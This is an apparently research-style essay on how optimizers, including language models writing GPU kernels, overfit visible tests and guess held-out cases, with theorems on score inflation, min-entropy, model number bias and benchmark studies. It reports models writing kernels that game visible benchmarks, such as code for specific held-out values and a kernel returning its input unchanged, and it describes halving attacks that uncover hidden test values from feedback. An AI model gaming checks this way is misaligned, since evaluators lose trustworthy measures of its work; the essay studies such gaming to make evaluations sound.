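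Some of the smaller shortfalls may be timing errors. In a heat-flow task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 ever beat the starting kernel, so both ended with that kernel unchanged. Yet *Metal-Sci* reports held-out speeds of 0.86 and 0.82 times the starting kernel's. Gallego warns that such measurements can shift considerably with the chip's temperature and with what is already in its fast memory. The scientific suite's failures at 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97 are smaller than these two discrepancies. The cryptographic measurements look more reliable because repeated timings of three of the four kernels checked varied by less than 1%. Timing error could not plausibly explain the results of 0.34 and 0.23, or the two kernels that gave wrong answers.

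A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the grades, and Gallego reviewed them. For each grade, the model had to cite a specific piece of code or measurement, which others can check because the files are public. A second model graded the same 21 kernels without seeing the first set of grades, and agreed on 15. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62. Judged only on whether each case was benign, the two agreed on 18 of 21. The second model classed Opus's magnet and fluid results as noise, for instance, while Gallego kept them as grade D. The grades are therefore a reasonable guide to what can go wrong, but the exact number in each group is uncertain.

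The auditors examined only the 16 failures and the five successful kernels that had code for particular held-out values. The other 32 successful kernels could contain neglected code that their one held-out configuration didn't reach.

In the main experiment, each model had only one run per task, all on one type of chip. Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs. The sumcheck failure came back in a different form, as described above, and a successful kernel succeeded again. In the multiplication task with the 0.34 result, none of the ten new kernels beat the starting one, so there was no visible gain to lose. The 0.34 result shows that such a loss is possible, but these runs are too few to estimate how often it happens.

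It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Gallego attributes the failures to selection, since nobody told the models to favour the visible tests. In three runs traced round by round, the visible and held-out speeds rose together until a particular change entered the best kernel. The visible speed then kept rising, but the held-out result either fell below the starting speed or became wrong. The rule of keeping the better kernel accepted these changes.

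But a model may write such code without any search. In a single attempt, with no scores from earlier rounds, GPT-5.5 wrote the kernel that returns its input unchanged. Models also bring habits to every task. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models to write kernels for ten input sizes and looked at how the kernels divided the work into blocks. For matrix multiplication, three block settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, regardless of the requested size. The models also optimized less reliably for unusual sizes. When a kernel is slow at an unusual held-out size, the model's habits may therefore be a cause, as well as the scores it received. Running the same models for the same number of rounds without showing them any speeds would help separate the two causes.

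## What makes an axis enumerable, and what follows from it?

An optimizer can prepare separately for a held-out value only if it lists that value in advance. Its chance of listing the right one depends on how the tester picks values, how many values a candidate can handle one by one, and what information the optimizer has about the tester's choice. An axis that is easy to list in one test may therefore be impractical to list in another.

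### The chance that a draw is on the list

Let μ_max be the probability of the most likely test value. If the blur filter's tester picks one of the 3,801 widths uniformly at random, μ_max is 1/3,801, or about 0.026%. If the tester uses 2,048 half the time out of habit and otherwise picks at random, μ_max is about 50%.

L is the number of values the candidate names, which are the values its code treats separately while treating all others alike. The filter with four fast routines has L = 4. No named value has a probability above μ_max, so a fresh draw lands on a named value with probability at most L·μ_max. For a random width, this bound is 4/3,801, or about one test in 950. For the tester with the habit, the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%, and the actual probability is just over 50%.

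Both calculations have to use the probabilities as the optimizer sees them. If it learns that the tester only uses multiples of 16, 238 widths remain, and the best single guess succeeds 0.42% of the time, 16 times as often as before. *Quantum Authentication and Encryption with Key Recycling* (2016) relies on the general rule that learning a fact that had probability p of being true can raise the best guess's chance of success by a factor of at most 1/p. Unlikely facts are therefore the most dangerous to reveal. Only four widths in the range are powers of two, and three of them are in the visible tests, so an optimizer that learns the hidden width is a new power of two can work out that it is 2,048.

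An axis is enumerable if the optimizer can feasibly write a list that will probably contain the test value. It is diffuse if L·μ_max stays tiny for any list the optimizer can feasibly write.

### Measuring guessability in bits

Security researchers have the same problem with keys and passwords. *Design and Analysis of Stability-Guaranteed PUFs* (2017), a paper on hardware signatures, describes a game in which an attacker has one guess at a secret. The best guess is the most probable value, so the attacker succeeds with probability μ_max. *Min-entropy* expresses this in bits:

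H_min = −log₂ μ_max

*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) explains that an attacker with L guesses should try values in order from most to least likely. The chance of success is the sum of the L largest probabilities, which is at most L·μ_max, where μ_max is the largest single probability. A random filter width has 11.9 bits of min-entropy, while the habitual tester's width has only 1 bit.

Shannon entropy, the better-known measure of uncertainty, averages over all the values, so it can be high even when one value is very likely. For the habitual tester it is 6.9 bits, the same as for about 120 equally likely widths, even though one guess succeeds half the time. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives a similar example with two programs that leak parts of a 64-bit secret. The first sometimes reveals the whole secret, so a single guess succeeds more than one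 time in eight. The second always reveals the last nine bits, which leaves a guess with one chance in 2⁵⁵, yet it leaks more by Shannon's measure.

If the tester uses a random-number generator, we can calculate μ_max from its settings. If a person or a language model picks the value, we have to estimate μ_max by asking for many values and counting repeats. Repeats can reveal a favourite value, but their absence is weak evidence that there isn't one. Fifty picks with no repeats would show, with 95% confidence, only that no value has more than about a 9% chance of being picked. A candidate that names four values could still be right up to about 36% of the time.

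### Where the guesses come from

An optimizer can enumerate an axis most easily when the task description discloses its values, as three descriptions did with Gallego's held-out values. It can also find values in published standards. The Kyber task needs a modulus, and Gallego points out that only a few suitable ones are in common use: 3329 for Kyber, 8380417 for the Dilithium standard, and 12289 for the Falcon standard. A program with three branches covers them all. Gallego therefore advises testers to treat any axis with a short public list of possible values as already compromised.

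That is a sensible precaution, but a model that could name a value doesn't always do so. In Gallego's runs that didn't disclose the values, no model wrote a branch for 8380417, though one prepared for the standard hash length of 32 bytes.

Optimizers can also guess held-out values by continuing a pattern. Gallego recommends choosing a held-out size off the natural grid, because the sizes 192 and 1,536 exposed programs tuned for powers of two. But these sizes also follow a pattern, since 192 is halfway between the visible sizes 128 and 256, and 1,536 between 1,024 and 2,048.

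For each of the ten scientific tasks, an optimizer could have listed the midpoints between neighbouring visible sizes, any power of two missing from the sequence, and the next power of two after it. (In one task, every size is a power of two plus one.) These lists would have had three or four entries for eight of the tasks and seven for a ninth, and would have included the held-out size in all nine. In the tenth task, the held-out size was 2,744 particles, which is 14³, and the visible sizes are also cubes. Such a rule is much easier to find when we already know the held-out sizes. Still, sizes like these are good tests only if the optimizer doesn't look for such a rule, while the validity of a randomly drawn size doesn't depend on whether it looks.

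### Can one model guess another's test cases?

A tester may ask a language model to choose the held-out cases, and the optimizer may be a language model too. If both tend to pick the same cases, a case that looks arbitrary can be easy for the optimizer to guess.

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, 75,600 times in all. Between 1 and 10, the models usually favoured 7. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it about 80% of the time, which gives 0.3 bits of min-entropy, compared with 3.3 for a fair draw. Between 1 and 100, popular answers included 37, 47 and 73, and four of the six models never chose a number below 20 or above 90. Even a large increase in temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, made little difference for several models.

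People have similar tastes in numbers. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people whose favourites between 1 and 100 included 7, 37, 73 and 77. So a tester who chooses a width of 1,371 because it looks arbitrary hasn't made a random draw. Training models to be helpful assistants seems to make the bias toward certain choices worse. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models without that training spread their choices much more evenly.

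Those were small or older models, but Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports the same problem in newer ones. Irregular, a security company, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times. Standard strength calculators rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits, but Irregular estimated 27 bits from the frequency of each character. Someone who guessed the most common password would have been right 36% of the time, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 1.5 bits.

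GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced obvious but different patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v", and 41 of Gemini's 50 began with "K" or "k". None of Claude's 50 passwords appears in the other two lists. Knowing which model chose a value can therefore make it much easier to guess, but patterns from a different model may be a poor guide.

Models agree more often when there are only a few options. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If all players choose with the same probabilities, this chance can't exceed μ_max, so frequent matches are a sign of an easily guessed answer. When told simply to pick an option, models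 matched one another more often than people did, and models from the same family matched even more often. When told to coordinate, people did clearly better than models on the Nottingham questions, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. More reasoning didn't reliably help the models.

The evidence on longer answers is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier work compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. The models' answers still passed a high similarity threshold two to three times as often as answers to the same request that express different ideas, which are a fairer comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds that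 most pairs of models resemble each other more than pairs of people do. Repeated answers from one model had a similarity of 0.857, against 0.750 for answers from different models, which fits the pattern in the passwords. But two answers can be similar without being the same test case, and a program that names exact values benefits only from exact matches.

Model-written tests can also favour the model that wrote them without any exact match. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) calls this *self-bias*, and *Silencer* (2025) measured averages of 0.103 and 0.058 on two tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that models' solutions easily passed tests the models had written. They also took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with many model-generated tests, and submitted them to the programming site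 LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

Writing more tests of the same kind has diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues estimate that n tests are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' success at catching an error. If ρ is 0.05, 100 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and no number of tests is equivalent to more than 20.

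### What Gallego proves about named values

Gallego turns the advice to avoid enumerable axes into three theorems, B.8, B.9 and B.10. They concern a pool of N test cases that the tester draws at random and reuses throughout the search. The candidate has a base score, and its score on each value it names can be up to σ above or below that base. It treats all unnamed values alike. In the earlier attack on the filter, the base score and σ were both half a mark.

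By Theorem B.8, the attack works when the candidate can use the values it names to divide the test cases into m equally likely groups. The optimizer can then compare the groups in pairs, as it did with the 12 bands of widths. After m/2 yes-or-no replies, the expected inflation is at least (σ/8)·√(m/N).

By **Theorem B.9**, this division into two or more equal groups is impossible if L·μ_max is less than one half. The named values then account for less than half of the draws. The candidate can't tell the remaining values apart, so they form one group with more than half of the probability.

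**Theorem B.10** limits what the optimizer can gain in other ways, including from unequal groups:

expected inflation ≤ 2σL · √(μ_max / N)

To prove the bound, we compare each value's count in the pool with its expected count. These differences sum to zero over all values, so any excess among the unnamed values must match a shortfall among the named ones. Because the candidate treats the unnamed values alike, we can write the whole inflation in terms of the L named values, each with a weight of at most 2σ/N. A single value's count typically differs from its expected count by at most √(N·μ_max). Multiplying L, 2σ/N and √(N·μ_max) gives the bound.

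For the filter, suppose the optimizer names 12 individual widths and the pool has 48 photographs. With σ at 50 points, the cap is 2.8 points. The expected gain from comparing the 12 widths in pairs is only about 0.16 points, because most of them don't occur in the pool.

The proof assumes that the optimizer fixes its list of names before the tester draws the pool. Otherwise, the bound can fail badly. If the pool is one photograph at a secret width, the bound limits a candidate that names one width to a gain of 0.03σ. But the halving search found the width, 1,371, in 12 replies, and a candidate that names it afterwards gains almost the full σ. Theorem B.10 therefore protects a reused pool against guesses made in advance, but not if the pool's feedback lets the optimizer discover the values first.

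### One task, held out by modulus or by size

Gallego illustrates the theorems with the Kyber task. If the tester varies the modulus, a few branches cover the public menu. The tester can instead draw the problem size from about 100,000 possibilities, which makes μ_max around 10⁻⁵.

The comparison uses a pool of 2,048 cases and 128 groups or named values. On an enumerable axis, the attack's expected inflation is at least (σ/8)·√(128/2,048) = 0.031σ by Theorem B.8, and about 0.14σ in simulation. On the size axis, the inflation is at most 2σ × 128 × √(10⁻⁵/2,048) = 0.018σ by Theorem B.10. So a candidate that names sizes gains less than the attack's minimum expected gain on the enumerable axis.

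However, a menu of three moduli can't supply 128 groups. With two equally likely moduli, the guaranteed inflation on 2,048 cases is only 0.004σ. The cap for two named sizes is smaller, at 0.0003σ, so size remains the better axis, but both figures are too small to concern a tester. When each modulus has about a thousand cases in the pool, the pool represents the menu accurately, and chance differences give the optimizer little to exploit. The main risk with a short menu is that the tester uses it to support a claim about moduli that aren't on it.

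The value of μ_max also needs checking. Gallego draws the sizes *log-uniformly*, so a size between 1,000 and 2,000 is as likely as one between 10,000 and 20,000. This is a natural choice for problem sizes, but it makes each small size much more likely than each large one. If sizes run from a to b, the smallest has a probability of about 1/(a·ln(b/a)). The table shows how this affects the example for ranges that each contain about 100,000 sizes.

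| How the tester draws the size | μ_max | Cap on inflation with 128 names | Chance that a fresh draw is one of the 128 likeliest sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes equally likely | 0.001% | 0.018σ | 0.13% |
| Log-uniform, 100,000 to 200,000 | 0.0014% | 0.021σ | 0.18% |
| Log-uniform, 1,000 to 101,000 | 0.022% | 0.083σ | 2.6% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100,000 | 8.3% | 1.6σ | 45% |

The cap stays below the guaranteed 0.031σ only if the smallest size is at least about 17,000. With a smaller minimum, the example no longer shows what Gallego intends, although a fresh draw may still be hard to guess. If sizes range from 1,000 to 101,000, an optimizer that names the 128 most likely sizes will be right only 2.6% of the time. But if they range from 1 to 100,000, it can name every size up to 128 and be right almost half the time.

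### From a reused pool to a single final test

The theorems limit inflation on a pool that gives the optimizer feedback. Gallego's advice is about a held-out configuration that the tester uses once, after the search has ended, so the optimizer has no feedback from it to exploit and the theorems don't directly apply. We can instead justify the advice with the chance of hitting a named value.

Suppose a candidate scores g points higher on its named values than on all others. Let P be the chance that the tester draws a named value, and let Q be the share of named values in the population that the claim is about. Then:

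expected inflation = g · (P − Q)

Since P is at most L·μ_max, the expected inflation is at most g·L·μ_max. For the filter with four fast routines, g is 55 points. If the tester draws a width at random from all 3,801, the bound is 0.06 points. If the tester uses width 2,048 half the time, the expected inflation is about 27 points.

This calculation also shows that the condition in Theorem B.9 isn't enough to make a final test safe. Suppose a filter has a fast routine only for width 2,048, and a tester uses that width 30% of the time and otherwise draws a width at random. L·μ_max is then about 0.3, which is below one half, so no division into equal groups exists. But in three tests out of ten the filter scores 95%, although its population score is about 40%, and the expected inflation is 16.5 points. For a final test, L·μ_max has to be small compared with the error the tester can accept.

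If the tester draws from the population the claim is about, P equals Q and the expected inflation is zero, even on a short menu. A library that only has to support the moduli for Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon can have one routine for each, like the filter for the website with four widths. A good result would still be little evidence of how the library handles a fourth modulus.

A single draw can still mislead by chance. If the library works for two of the three moduli and the tester picks one at random, the library passes two times out of three. With only three values, the tester should check them all.

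### Ranges defeat a long list of values

A candidate can divide an axis with thousands of equally likely values into a few ranges and treat each range differently. Real programs often do this with conditions such as "width below 1,000", which covers hundreds of widths at once. The argument so far doesn't cover this case, because it was assumed that a candidate treats all the values it hasn't named alike.

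Gallego simulated both strategies on an axis with 25,600 equally likely values, allowing the optimizer 50 yes-or-no replies. Inflation from this kind of attack normally grows as σ√(k/N), where k is the number of replies, and the results are given as fractions of that value. An optimizer that named single values reached 0.017, while one that divided the axis into equally likely ranges reached 0.792, almost exactly the predicted 0.798.

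The attack needs two groups for each reply, so 50 replies require 100 groups. If each group is a range of 256 values, the groups cover the whole axis, and the optimizer learns from every case in the pool, as it would on an axis with only 100 values. Groups of one value each would cover only 0.4% of the axis, and few of those values would appear in the pool.

The earlier attack on 12 bands of widths worked for the same reason, although the widths themselves were diffuse. The attack would have worked equally well if the tester had allowed a million widths.

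Security researchers have a measure that allows for this. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) describes *g-vulnerability*, which assigns a reward to each combination of guess and secret, then finds the guess with the highest expected reward. If only an exact match earns a reward, this is the same as μ_max. But a guess can also earn a reward for being close to the secret or for correctly describing one of its properties. For example, an exact guess of a random filter width is right only 0.026% of the time, but the guess "between 1,001 and 2,000" is right 26% of the time.

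A final test that gives no feedback can also be misleading if the tester draws from some ranges more often than the claim implies. Suppose a filter works only for widths up to 894 pixels. A log-uniform draw from 200 to 4,000 lands in that range half the time, although it contains only 18% of the widths. If the claim gives every width equal weight, the filter's expected score is far too high, even though the optimizer couldn't have guessed any particular width. To avoid this, the tester has to give each range the same weight in the draw as it has in the claim.

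Some properties of the data need even fewer groups. In Gallego's bucket task, only the visible data spread points evenly over the buckets. No one could list every way to spread points over buckets, but an optimizer can exploit the visible data without such a list, because a method that suits even spreads will do well on every visible case and badly on most uneven ones. Gallego acknowledges that the theorems don't cover such programs. For both the data and the widths, what matters is how many groups of cases a candidate can treat differently and how much of the test falls in each, regardless of how many values the axis has.

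## Does testing on endless generated cases solve the problem?

A computer can generate more test cases than any optimizer could memorise, but every generator varies some properties of a case and keeps others the same. An optimizer can learn the properties that stay the same, so a high score on millions of generated cases may still be weak evidence about cases where those properties differ.

### Four billion levels of one game

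In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error, such as by playing a video game. Researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same levels, so they couldn't distinguish skill from memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to separate the two. The agent has to get from the far left of each level to a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A number called a seed determines the level, and there are 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion).

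Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the results for the better of the two neural networks they compared this way.

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
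| A new level every time | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, the score on those levels was 33 points higher than the score on new ones. With 16,000, the gap had almost disappeared. In a maze game, the gap was still 5.5 points with 32,000 training levels and closed only at about 128,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order and could reach the next level only by completing the current one. They became good at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned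 almost nothing about the game in general.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent with enough training levels can handle new levels from the same generator. But in CoinRun the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to look for coins and one that has learned to run to the right would get the same score, even if they were tested on all 4.3 billion levels. To show that an agent seeks coins, a tester has to use levels where the coin is somewhere else.

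A claim about new games has to be tested on new games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organizers gave entrants the 16 public Procgen games and created four more to evaluate submissions. This is a better test of general ability, but four games are a small sample however many levels they contain. If we treat them as random draws from all the games the claim is about, the earlier formula gives a margin of 68 points on a 100-point scale.

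Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, found that in some games, training on generated levels helped agents with new levels from the same generator. Even within one game, how well the agents did on levels designed by people depended heavily on the generator's design.

### Generated puzzles for language models

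Developers now train language models in a similar way, on puzzles whose answers a program can check. *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides over 100 generators, each of which can produce unlimited examples at adjustable difficulty. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, object that existing generators often rely on fixed puzzles or templates. They offer broader generators for problems in planning, logic, grammar, causal reasoning and algebra.

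Training on one kind of puzzle doesn't always help with another. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models that process both images and text on three kinds of picture puzzle, including jigsaws and rotated images. A model trained on one kind got better at that kind but worse at the others. Training on a mixture improved all three, but the model had practised each of them, so this isn't evidence about how it would do on a fourth.

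Some gains do carry over to very different tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that was trained only on logic puzzles in its last stages of training. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts on OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 16% to 36%. The model had probably learned mathematics earlier, and the puzzles may have made it better at using that knowledge, but this is still a large gain on a kind of problem that the puzzle generator never produced.

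*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also reports that puzzle training often improves performance in mathematics. But some results outside the puzzles rose at first and then fell, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the puzzles' fixed format. A tester who looked only at fresh puzzles of the same kind would have missed this decline.

### Five thousand questions from 100 templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all. The story and the solution steps stayed the same.

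Of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o scored 95% on both. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and hypothesised that language models imitate familiar solutions instead of reasoning logically.

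The 5,000 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a model that fails one version of a template is likely to fail others. If the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same template is 0.5, the formula that Ma and colleagues used for correlated tests makes 50 versions equivalent to about two independent questions, and all 100 templates equivalent to about 196. Endless versions would raise this only to 200. For a model that gets 90% right, the margin of error would be about 4 points, compared with 0.8 for 5,000 independent questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses these templates to test ways of detecting a model's mistakes, therefore concludes that a more precise result requires more templates, not more versions of each.

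This limit applies to claims about school mathematics in general. Someone who cares only about these 100 templates can get a precise score by generating more versions.

The comparison with the original questions is also weak, because there is only one original for each template. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blogpost, reanalysed the results as a case study in statistics. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under the blogpost's assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences between templates, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing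 for this removed the significance for half of those eight. Part of the fall may therefore come from harder arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more when they added an irrelevant remark to each question, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 95% to 63%, because it and other models often subtracted the small kiwis or made similar mistakes. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with remarks weren't public, so Claude wrote new ones, and accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose remark a sensible reader might have thought relevant. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

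This filter kept only 117 of 945 questions, and those may have been unusually easy. But filtering with Claude Opus kept about three times as many, and the drops were still not significant. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from ambiguous questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one of the models it tested, GPT-4o-mini.

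### New numbers in competition problems

School mathematics is easy for current models, so they may solve a new version of a problem whether or not they remember the original. Harder problems are a better test of familiarity with the original. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to turn existing problems into templates, paired with programs that calculate the answers, and then tested 16 models on fresh versions.

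On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, average accuracy fell from 84% to 70%, and all 16 models did worse. The fall was half as large for the 2025 competition, which had been public for less time. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is well known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. Cheng and colleagues give two examples in which a model solved the original problem, then applied a feature of that solution to a new version where it no longer worked.

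This pattern is good evidence that familiarity with the original problems had inflated the scores. Wrong answers in the new versions probably don't explain it, because experts accepted all 220 versions of competition-level problems they checked. The size of the effect is less certain, because there were only 30 AIME problems from 2024, with two new versions of each, and a fall of 14 points is about four problems out of 30. Cheng and colleagues calculate their margin of error from differences between models, but all the models faced the same problems. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old.

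*VAR-MATH* (2025) reports similar drops for older, smaller models on AIME problems with changed numbers. Even when models received partial credit for solving only some versions of a problem, accuracy on the 2025 problems fell by 4.6% for one model and 21.2% for another.

Testing with new numbers can't measure how a model handles a problem with a different structure. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of school mathematics questions as well as their names and numbers, and accuracy fell further than when only the names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues added conditions to their templates, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 82% on the ordinary versions, 65% with one added condition and 45% with two.

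They also gave that model 10,000 different practice questions, each with one extra condition, which they generated from 50 templates. The model became slightly better at questions from other templates with one extra condition but worse at those with two.

### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests whether image classifiers still work on damaged photographs. It has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. A tester can apply them to any number of photographs, but the list is short and public, so a developer could train a classifier on all 15 kinds.

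Researchers therefore agreed not to train on the listed kinds of distortion when they reported results, but they still trained on others, a method called *data augmentation*. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a gap in this rule. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur, so a classifier trained on such images does better on motion blur without having been trained on it directly.

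Mintun and colleagues measured how closely 512 combinations of distortions resembled each of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, closer resemblance clearly correlated with fewer errors. This suggested that methods that did well on ImageNet-C might do worse on damage that looked different.

To test this, they created 30 new kinds of damage and chose the ten least like the listed ones. They adjusted the strength of the damage so that a classifier with standard training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one.

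| Training method | Errors on listed damage | Errors on new damage | Improvement over standard: listed | Improvement over standard: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

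AugMix and Patch Gaussian looked equally good on the listed damage. AugMix, which combines many simple distortions, kept more than half of its improvement on the new damage. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept about an eighth. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the two methods' ImageNet-C scores.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five classifiers that relied mainly on other methods, such as more training data or a different network design. Three of them made fewer errors on the new set and none did worse by more than 1.1 points, so the new damage wasn't simply harder for every good classifier.

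The new set is small too, with only ten kinds of damage. Leaving out two of them shrinks Patch Gaussian's improvement over standard training to 0.2 points. Mintun and colleagues point out that anyone making claims about unknown kinds of damage should measure a test's size by how many kinds it includes, and by that count even ImageNet-C is tiny. ImageNet-C also has obvious omissions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that it includes three kinds of noise and four of blur, but none that hide part of the image, shift it or rotate it.

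These results extend the earlier argument about values an optimizer can name. Patch Gaussian has no special code for any of the listed kinds of damage, and its developers didn't need to know which kind a tester would use. Their training images only had to resemble several of the kinds on the list.

### Secret puzzles in a public format

People write the puzzles in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, by hand rather than producing them with a public generator. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

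*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' report on that year's competition, describes how they protect ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. Anyone can study the public puzzles, but a semi-private set of 120 puzzles determines scores during the competition, and a private set of another 120 determines the final result. The organizers publish the best scores only on these two hidden sets. They acknowledge that sending the semi-private puzzles to companies' models over the internet may have leaked them.

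An optimizer that can't see the private puzzles can still prepare for their format by making altered copies of the public puzzles or writing a generator for similar ones. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the best program in the 2024 competition, which solved about 54% of the private puzzles, used large numbers of altered examples. Such preparation is legitimate if the claim is only about more ARC puzzles, but it makes the score weaker evidence of a general ability to find rules in unfamiliar material.

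The format also contains clues that its designers didn't intend. Language models usually receive each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, where each digit stands for a colour and the order of the digits is supposed to be meaningless. But when Beger and colleagues asked models to explain their rules for a simpler set of puzzles, some explanations relied on that order. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 used the order of the digits and got the right answer.

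In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, and GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model may have been familiar with the usual format from training, it may have been using the order of the digits as a clue, or the symbols may have been harder for it to process.

Models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the simpler puzzles from digits but only 6% from images, while people solved 73% from images. The gap is poor evidence that o3 depended on a familiar format, because the models often described the right rule from the images but couldn't apply it correctly, and they often misjudged the size of the grid.

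Familiarity can't explain every success on ARC. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, describes a very small program called CompressARC that starts with no training and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games with no instructions. ARC Prize (2026) argues that no one can memorise the games because some are hidden. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with the help of software built for the purpose, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. One comparison can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why hidden games are necessary, since the score on the known game alone would have been almost entirely misleading. Hidden games offer less protection if they closely resemble the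 public ones, because software built for the public games may then work on them too.

### How 33 tests can cover 17 billion settings

Software testers have long dealt with systems that have too many combinations of settings to check one by one. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system with 34 on/off switches, which has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, combinations. It shows that 33 tests are enough if no failure depends on more than three switches, and 85 are enough if none depends on more than four.

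SBA Research (2019) gives a smaller example with ten on-off switches. The switches form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, which makes 960 combinations to check. Each test sets all ten switches, so it checks one combination in every group at once, and 13 well-chosen tests cover all 960. Testers call such a set of tests a *covering array*.

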